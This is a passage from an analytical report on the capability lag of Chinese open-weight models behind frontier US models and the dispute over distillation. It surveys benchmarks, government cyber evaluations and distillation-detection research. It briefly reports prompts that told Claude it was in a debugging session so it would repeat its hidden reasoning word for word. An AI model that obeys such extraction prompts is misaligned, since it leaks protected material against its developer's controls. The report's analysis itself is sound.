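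Also, a lag can be measured only after a follower has caught up. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later, on January 20, 2025. Nobody could know on that day how long followers would take to match OpenAI's newest model. The figures below likewise show how long followers took to close past gaps.

### The lag on broad indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of 3 months, or about 7 points. In its May 2026 update, Epoch AI (2026) found that the lag had averaged 4 months, or 8 points, since January.

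The lag in months doesn't convert neatly into the gap in points. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The mismatch may be partly because the frontier advances in jumps. A follower can match a model from four months ago and still trail by 8 points if a leader has just released a much better one.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The ranges for most other models also extend further above the score than below it, so the models probably share many of the errors, and the ranking is more reliable than the ranges suggest.

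Epoch's table also lists training compute for some models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 almost six months earlier with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about a tenth of the training compute. As with R1 and o1, many things besides distillation could explain the difference in compute.

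Sources disagree on whether the gap is growing. SCSP, reading approximate values off Epoch's chart, put the gap between American and Chinese models at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, along with an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. That 18-point gap is twice the one in June, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so the two aren't directly comparable.

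### Government evaluations

Two government bodies test followers' models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it 8 months behind.

CAISI's method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

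pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put ability on a scale where a model's odds of solving a task are 10 times higher for every additional 400 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the predicted success rate is 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

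In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder says that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. CAISI did commit to its benchmarks in advance, run DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. The choice of benchmarks still matters. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The GLM-5.2 results don't include ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done poorly, so the drop in estimated lag from 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 6 for GLM-5.2 may partly reflect different tests.

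In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the lag in cybersecurity alone. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

The institute also uses simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when Anthropic released it. UK AISI treats the network results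 as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on its tests had narrowed. However, the institute warned that followers might not repeat the jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later results suggest the warning was reasonable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

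| Measurement in 2026 | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May, general index | Best open-weight models | 4 |
| CAISI, May, five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July, overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, July, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, September, reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models | About 7 |
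| Epoch AI, October, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

No follower matches the frontier on any of these measurements. Qian likewise observes in the ChinaTalk essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models months behind.

### The same models on public and held-out tests

Developers tend to report smaller gaps than independent testers find. DeepSeek's report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI measured a lag of 8 months. One possible reason is that CAISI included held-out tests, whose questions weren't public when the developers trained their models.

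The table shows CAISI's results in percentages. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 contains visual puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of hacking challenges.

| Test | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini |
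|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 | 73 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 | 32 |
| PortBench | Held out | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Held out | 79 | 63 | 46 | | |

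The contrast between public and held-out tests is clearest in software engineering. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 16 on PortBench. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but the model scored 18 points below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Percentages make gaps near the top of a test look small, so odds are a fairer comparison. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5's score of 96% gives odds of a correct answer of 24 to 1, and DeepSeek's 90% gives 9 to 1, a ratio of 2.7. The same ratio is 1.3 on FrontierScience, 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2 and 4.5 on PortBench. The PortBench figure is approximate because the test gives partial credit. The held-out gaps are larger by this measure too.

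But the largest ratio, 5.2, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Followers seem to trail further on long or unfamiliar tasks, even when the questions are available. UK AISI also found a longer lag on simulated networks than on short tasks. Some of the apparent difference between public and held-out tests may therefore be due to task length.

The most systematic comparison is *How far behind are open models*, which covers nine public and eight private benchmarks. The private ones include FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), the ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML (a machine-learning test the analysts run themselves). For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Across about 110 crossings, open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks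 and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. Counting only Chinese open models hardly changed the results after mid-2024.

Several features of the method probably make the lag look too long, especially on private tests:

- An open model that crosses several thresholds at once can add more than one lag to the results, although the analysts count each pair of models only once per benchmark. In the discussion under the analysis, one of them considered a hypothetical score of 40% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. He agreed that it would give a lag of 5 months behind the newest closed models it matched, and also one of 8 to 9 months behind an older one.
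- Testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep private questions from reaching the developers, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.
- OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material, and ARC's semi-private questions pass through the closed developers' systems during testing. Both could raise the leaders' scores.

The first of these biases also affects public tests. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the models on its own servers, and it still found large gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The difference between public and held-out tests is therefore probably real, though the 8-to-10-month figure may be too high. The analysts suspect that the gap on real work is even larger, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that are convenient to test, but they call this speculation.

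### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had very different results within a week. It came out on July 16 and within hours took first place on a public coding leaderboard run by the ranking site Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. No Chinese model had led that ranking before.

On July 23 the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41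 flaws.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, which the institutes had previously seen from only four publicly released closed models. So Kimi K3 could sometimes do what the leaders did, but much less reliably. The 100-million-token limit may also have stopped models that use many tokens per step before they had gone as far as they could.

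Kimi K3's standing differs between ExploitBench and Arena's leaderboard, which measure different skills. Both are public, so the difference isn't explained by whether a test is public or held out. The institutes call their own results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted them to a few tests.

GLM-5.3's results also diverged. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, Epoch's cyber index put the model 6 to 7 months behind.

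### The test that GLM 5.1 won

A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 states that models built by unauthorised distillation don't replicate the original's full performance, but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". A day later, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* with a counterexample, GLM 5.1, which critics allege Zhipu distilled from Claude Opus 4.6.

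The test consisted of ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a security flaw on its own. Lebovic's group had discovered the flaws itself and hadn't published them. One allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a large American bank. Each model had budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, as did Qwen 3.6 Plus, another model that critics say learned from Opus 4.6. A much smaller Qwen model beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

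Memorising benchmark questions couldn't have produced these results. The test could also reveal misleading public scores, since the earlier Qwen 3.5 had done well on public benchmarks but did very badly here.

However, ten scenarios of one kind are a small sample. The closed model may also have been at a disadvantage, because its safeguards can block attempts at hacking. CAISI turned off some safeguards on the newest American models for its capability tests, which an ordinary customer can't do. Zhipu's progress looks less impressive on UK AISI's larger set of tasks, where the next version, GLM-5.2, only equalled Opus 4.6 in June. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April, also beat GLM 5.1 on Lebovic's own test.

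The memorandum is right that these models haven't matched the best American ones overall. GLM 5.1's ECI score is about 5 points below that of Opus 4.6. But "select benchmarks" understates what followers have achieved. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by 8 months, which means it performed like GPT-5 across several fields, including on tests that DeepSeek didn't choose. A model behind the frontier can also do consequential work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

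The memorandum's claim about cost is harder to test, because the price of using a model gives little evidence of what it cost to develop. That price depends on the model's running costs and the company's profit margin. Followers' models are cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

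### What a larger held-out gap can show

If a model does much better on public tests than on comparable private ones, its developer has probably trained too narrowly. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have concentrated on similar problems and chosen the version that scored best. Either way, the public score overstates how well the model will do on unfamiliar work. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark interprets UK AISI's results this way, suggesting that open-weight models can look strong but lack some of the closed models' ability to generalise.

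The gap between public and held-out results doesn't establish that distillation caused the weakness. Training on a million purchased answers to benchmark-like questions would produce this pattern, but so would RL on such questions without a teacher. Less pre-training compute could have the same effect if breadth depends more on pre-training than benchmark scores do. Separating these explanations would require the laboratory tests described earlier, which need a clean base model that followers rarely provide.

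Leading companies distil some models, such as OpenAI's "mini" models and Google's Flash models, from their own larger ones. These models offer a partial check, because the companies had full access to the teachers. The models' ECI scores compare as follows.

| Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5 mini | 145.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | 148.7 | 7.4 |
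| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 150.9 | 2.5 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores, and the smallest is well within the uncertainty.)

GPT-5.4 mini is about as far behind GPT-5.4 as open-weight models are behind the frontier on average. It also scored slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. OpenAI had GPT-5.4's weights and complete reasoning traces, and presumably accepted some loss of ability to make the mini model cheaper to run.

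CAISI's results allow a more direct comparison with followers. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 overall, close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800. The two models are within 3 points of each other on GPQA Diamond, FrontierScience, SWE-bench Verified, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and both fall far behind GPT-5.5 on the last two. One would expect this pattern if distillation transfers exam skills more easily than the ability to carry out long, unfamiliar tasks, but also if any model built more cheaply than the best ones loses that ability first, whether or not it was distilled.

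## The dispute over how much of the followers' progress came from distillation

Benchmark scores alone can't show how much of the followers' progress came from distillation, and the two sides interpret the other evidence very differently. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mostly supplies starting examples and contributes a shrinking share of a finished model's performance.

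### Why followers might depend on it

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation must be central. They also say it makes development much faster and cheaper, but give no figure for either. Anthropic said in its February announcement, quoted by Interconnects, that competitors can acquire capabilities in "a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost.

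The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a fuller case in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026). It argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if these campaigns weren't worth the money. That is probably right, but queries cost so little relative to research budgets that even a small benefit would justify them.

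CNAS is more persuasive on the mechanism. A problem is useless for RL if the student fails every attempt at it. SFT on a stronger model's solutions raises the student's success rate, which can make many more problems useful. For example, if SFT raises the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 5% (invented numbers) and the student makes 16 attempts at each problem, as R1-Zero did, the share of problems with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 56%.

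Distillation also saves followers scarce compute, since the teacher runs on American hardware. Interconnects agrees on this point and calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. Its example is Olmo 3, whose developers used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data. Training the largest Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours at $2 each. Generating the data may therefore have taken more GPU time than the final training, though the comparison is rough because the chips differed.

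CNAS also sees China's lack of companies selling expert-written data and RL environments as a sign of dependence. Kevin Xu reports the same shortage in his newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Interconnects) after visits to leading Chinese laboratories. One team had tried local data vendors and found the quality poor. But Xu thinks the shortage would be easy to fix because selling data has low barriers to entry. He expects a loss of access to cause only a temporary setback.

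Xu also thought laboratories inside large technology companies had much less need to distil, since they can use their parent companies' data. Anthropic's later disclosures count against this, because Alibaba had by far the most exchanges, but they don't refute it, since a company may collect a lot of text it didn't need.

### Why the followers' own training might matter more

Lambert agrees that frontier models' answers are useful in SFT, which typically uses datasets of about a million prompts. He says they help most when a developer enters a new field, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. But the developer must then generate and filter more examples, polish the model's behaviour and run extensive RL. Before RL grew to its present scale, SFT provided a larger share of the improvement over the base model, so distillation mattered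 more. The blog addxorrol (2026) also attributes most of the past year's progress in coding and mathematics to RL.

Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, as the OpenThoughts experiments showed. The developers of Olmo and OpenThoughts have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models. If a smaller open model is as good a teacher, a follower may not need Claude or GPT.

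DeepSeek's case offers some support for this view. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek had far fewer recorded exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's strongest. Anthropic has since reported 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek in July, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was already on the market in April, so those exchanges can't explain its performance. The argument assumes that Anthropic detected most of DeepSeek's earlier use, and it doesn't account for distillation from models other than Claude.

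Both sides can be right about the same model, because they count different things. In the invented example, if RL went on to raise the success rate from 5% to 80%, it would account for 75 of the roughly 80 points gained. The teacher would account for only 5, but without it the early part of RL might have taken many times as much compute. Lambert's claim that RL produces most of the improvement is therefore compatible with large savings from distillation. The size of the saving depends on the next-best way to get from 0.1% to 5%. A developer could sample many more attempts and train on the rare successes, pay people to write solutions, or use an older open model as the teacher.

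In an article quoted in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the investors Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler say that distillation shortens "the costly final gap" between a strong base model and a near-frontier system. Distillation may therefore explain much of a Chinese model's lead over American open models even if it explains only a small part of what the model can do.

### Whether frontier models teach during RL

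Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks distillation has become more valuable as reinforcement learning (RL) has grown. In his view, Chinese laboratories don't have to create RL environments from scratch, because they can use frontier models as teachers and improve quickly at much lower cost. He also cautions against crediting distillation with all of their success.

Lambert replied that distillation doesn't work this way. He says models that grade answers during RL are messy and wouldn't help much, and that followers can't afford to use Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model at the time, as a grader. Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek used Claude for grading, but Lambert thinks the small number of samples suggests a minor experiment or preparation for an internal grading model. Interconnects had earlier called live grading by Claude extremely unlikely because DeepSeek's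 access was spread over so many accounts.

The strength of Lambert's objection about cost depends on the task. DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B used about 5 million attempts. If each was 5,000 tokens long, having a grader read them all would cost about $130,000 at $5 per million input tokens. For agentic attempts of 100,000 tokens, it would cost $2.6 million. Fable would presumably cost more, so the objection is strongest for long tasks and top models. But a capable grader is also most useful on long tasks. CNAS gives the example of judging whether a model has converted a whole codebase to another language without breaking any feature, which a simple program can't check.

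Part of the disagreement is about words. Lambert accepts that a developer that trains on a teacher's solutions benefits from the teacher's RL without using the teacher in its own RL. Thompson goes further by suggesting that this spares followers from building RL environments. MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments gives some reason to doubt that.

### Kimi K3 and the 15 days

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has become the test case because officials named both the student model and the teacher model. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He said an internal platform let Moonshot switch between access methods to avoid detection. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in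 September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3. Moonshot denied the accusations, according to a CNN report carried by Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*.

The dates make the claim harder to believe. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports that Fable became public on July 1, only 15 days before K3's preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
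|---|---|
| Early in the year | Reported cutoff of K3's training data |
| April or May | K3 is already in internal tests, according to a pseudonymous commentator |
| June 9 | Anthropic publishes the system card for Claude Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 becomes public |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases a preview of K3 |
| July 22 | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| July 27 | Moonshot's planned date for releasing K3's weights |

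Artificial Analysis scored Fable in June, so some people must have had access to it before July 1. If Moonshot could query Fable from June 9, it had 37 days to do so. Lambert concludes from the timing that Fable probably had no impact on K3 or on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models.

Collecting enough text would have been easy. Anthropic counted an average of 250,000 exchanges a day for Moonshot from May to July. If all of them had gone to Fable for 15 days, at 800 output tokens each, Moonshot would have had about 3 billion tokens, compared with 4.3 billion in the R1 examples. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, estimates in *On Kimi K3* that the model uses about 50 billion parameters per token. Fine-tuning it on 3 billion tokens would require 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁹), or 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On 512 GPUs like those DeepSeek used, at 25% utilisation, that would take less than two hours.

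RL takes much longer. MiniMax-M1's RL stage took three weeks on 512 GPUs, and K3 is a far larger model that also needed testing before release. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers in a late round of fine-tuning, but it probably didn't base all of K3's post-training on them. The early data cutoff doesn't rule out a late round, since cutoffs usually describe pre-training data.

To prove the charge, the accusers would need time-stamped records of Moonshot's requests to Fable and evidence that the answers went into K3 before its release. To show that the answers mattered, they would also need to compare K3 with a version trained without them. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence behind the accusation. The later advisory gives no date or exchange count for Fable either. Moonshot could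 rebut the charge with a saved version of K3 from before June 9 that scores about as well as the released one. A pseudonymous account on X claimed that K3 was in internal tests by April or May, which would be evidence of this kind, but nobody has confirmed it.

### What K3's abilities suggest about its teacher

K3 did well on tests from outside Moonshot. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Fable on another. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says that Moonshot's own benchmarks also generally put K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 and behind Fable. If K3 is better than the older Claude models, copying them can't fully explain its performance. Either K3 also learned from Fable, or Moonshot's own work made it better than the models it learned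 from.

K3's size is an obvious alternative explanation. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and Moonshot claims that its new architecture and training recipe make scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's performance but accounts for nowhere near all of it. Dean Ball wrote that distillation can't explain away K3's performance, and his view carries some weight because he works for OpenAI, one of the companies complaining about distillation.

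An early unofficial result put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Fable had given K3 a lot of extra help, K3 should have scored above the trend, unless something else held it back. The result is weaker evidence about distillation in general, because earlier Chinese models may also have learned from Claude, and the trend would already include that help.

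A more specific theory is that K3 is weak in cybersecurity because it was trained on answers from Fable, which refuses most cyber tasks and so would have provided few examples of them. By the same reasoning, K3 should also be weak in biology. Fable refused most of the requests in GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of computational biology, yet Mowshowitz reports that K3 exceeded expectations on that test. Other possible explanations for the weakness in cybersecurity are that Moonshot left cyber tasks out of K3's training data or that K3 is worse at long chains of reasoning.

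Kratsios alleged in his post that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. If so, extra compute may also account for some of the improvement in K3 that people attribute to Fable.

### Models that call themselves Claude

K3 sometimes says that it is Claude. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) puts the rate at 15% but doesn't say how it was measured. Lambert thinks such mistakes come from training on another model's reasoning tokens, because next-token prediction also teaches the student the phrases that tend to appear with them.

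*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which far less was enough. The researchers collected several models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed every example that named a model or laboratory, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. They asked the fine-tuned models 22 questions about their identity, eight times each. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3.

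| Writer of the training answers | Calls itself GPT | Calls itself Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 54.0% |

The students had apparently learned from web text what Claude's writing looks like and that a model writing that way calls itself Claude. When the researchers rewrote Sonnet 4's answers in broken "caveman" English, the effect almost vanished in two of three models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 percentage points to 28. Students also tended to name older, better-known models from the right family rather than their actual teacher. The experiment was small, with one training run per setting.

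A model that calls itself Claude was therefore probably trained on text in Claude's style, but a thousand answers could be enough to cause this, and some of the text may have come from the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese what model it is. A model that doesn't claim to be Claude may still have been distilled from it, because later training can suppress these claims.

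Shared phrases have the same weakness. Mowshowitz notes that K3 scored almost as high as Claude on a flattery test named after the phrase "You're absolutely right!", and wonders whether distillation was the cause. A student model can pick up such a habit without the teacher's skill. In the identity experiment, a large Qwen model came to call itself Claude 40% of the time but kept its positions on sensitive Chinese political questions.

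### Tests designed to find the teacher

Researchers have begun to develop statistical tests for distillation that don't rely on a model's descriptions of itself. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the student's weights and the suspected teacher's API, but they tested their method on image models.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the suspect with an earlier model from the same developer. In its simplest form, the score for a suspected teacher is the average over that teacher's answers of

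log S(y|x) − log R(y|x)

where S(y|x) is the probability that the suspect gives to answer y after prompt x, and R(y|x) is the probability that the earlier model gives it. A score that is much higher for one teacher than for others suggests that the suspect learned from that teacher in between. Outsiders could try this on K3, because earlier Kimi models have open weights. But the method assumes at most one teacher, and the agencies list more than a dozen for Moonshot. They also say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for K2. If the earlier model learned from the same teacher as the suspect, the difference between them shrinks.

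A provider can also mark its model in advance. *How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes fine-tuning a teacher to shift the probabilities of 256 chosen tokens slightly up or down, in a secret pattern, whenever certain neurons are active. An investigator then checks how well the suspect model matches that pattern compared with 1,000 random ones. The test used a Qwen teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 1.5 billion.

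The method detected the student that had learned from the teacher's probabilities. When the student was trained on text alone, which is what a follower buys, the match fell short of the researchers' own threshold. A random pattern would match that well 1.2% of the time by one calculation and 3.5% by another. Those rates would be too high for checking many suspects. An investigator who tested one innocent model for the marks of 12 teachers, and accepted any match at the 3.5% level, would have a 35% chance of wrongly accusing its developer of distilling at least one of them.

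Even a reliable detector would identify only the teacher, without measuring how much the student gained. A planted mark also can't be used to detect models that learned from the teacher before the provider added the mark.

### The advisory's list of teachers for DeepSeek

The agencies list twelve American models as DeepSeek's sources for V3 and R1, but many of them came out after V3 and R1 did. The agencies might have meant later versions, and Mowshowitz's history of Chinese releases includes three: R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2. The table shows whether some of the listed American models came out early enough to help train each of these later versions.

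| Listed teacher and release date | R1, January 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, late May 2025 | No | Only 6 days earlier | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, early August 2025 | No | No | About 2 weeks earlier | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, late September 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |

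The later versions resolve most of the conflict, but the advisory doesn't name them and describes R1 as released in early 2025. The distillation period it gives, late 2024 to mid-2025, also ends before Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out. The agencies probably meant the V3 and R1 families and misstated when the campaign ended, but the advisory doesn't confirm this.

On that reading, most of the list is irrelevant to the R1 that started the controversy, because only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model the agencies call GPT-4 Mini were available in time. OpenAI's accusation in early 2025 concerned o1, which isn't on the list.

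The entry for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights, so using it is hardly evidence of covert access to a closed model.

### Hidden reasoning and restricted models

If followers depend heavily on reasoning traces, hiding the traces should slow them down. OpenAI never showed o1's full reasoning, and Google stopped showing Gemini's after researchers had built on it. Followers kept improving, but these measures never completely cut off their access to traces. Anthropic's September report quotes prompts that told Claude it was in a debugging session and should repeat its reasoning word for word, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). R1's complete traces were also openly available by then.

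It is unclear how much hiding the reasoning traces would hinder distillation. Lambert thinks a frontier model's answers would be very hard to train on without them. But in OpenAI's internal experiment, a student trained on summaries and final answers did about as well after RL as one trained on the traces, and sometimes better.

Restricted models offer a cleaner test of whether followers depend on distillation, because followers can't distill a model they can't query. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but limited access to it. More than three months later, Mowshowitz judged K3 still solidly behind it. That lag is consistent with dependence on distillation, but a follower with less compute would also need time to match a large jump without distillation.

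### Models with different teachers

R1-Zero came close to R1 in competition mathematics without learning from worked solutions, which is the best evidence that RL can replace a teacher's traces in that field. Microsoft has since presented its own model that learned to reason from scratch. But neither DeepSeek nor Microsoft could be sure that its pre-training data contained no text from other models. Olmo 3's pre-training data contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, for example, and web text now includes many reasoning traces.

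According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Yet the early unofficial result on the Epoch index put Moonshot's K3 ahead of the models from Meta, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Access to a strong teacher and a lot of compute evidently didn't guarantee a better model than K3. But Musk didn't say how much xAI had distilled, so this comparison can't measure how much distillation helps.

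Meyer and Buhler treat open models as a natural experiment. American developers have to follow the frontier companies' terms and can't train on their models' outputs, while Chinese developers train on them anyway and have better open models. The two groups also differ in money, staff and experience, so distillation isn't the only possible cause of the gap.

Some American developers now train on outputs from Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to create early training data for its open model Inkling, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Thompson says the company got the starting examples it needed for RL from Chinese models, and Lambert says distillation plays the same role in China. A developer can therefore get those examples from an open model behind the frontier. Chinese companies that lost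 access to Claude could do the same with one another's models, at least for skills those models already have.

### What losing access would do to the lag

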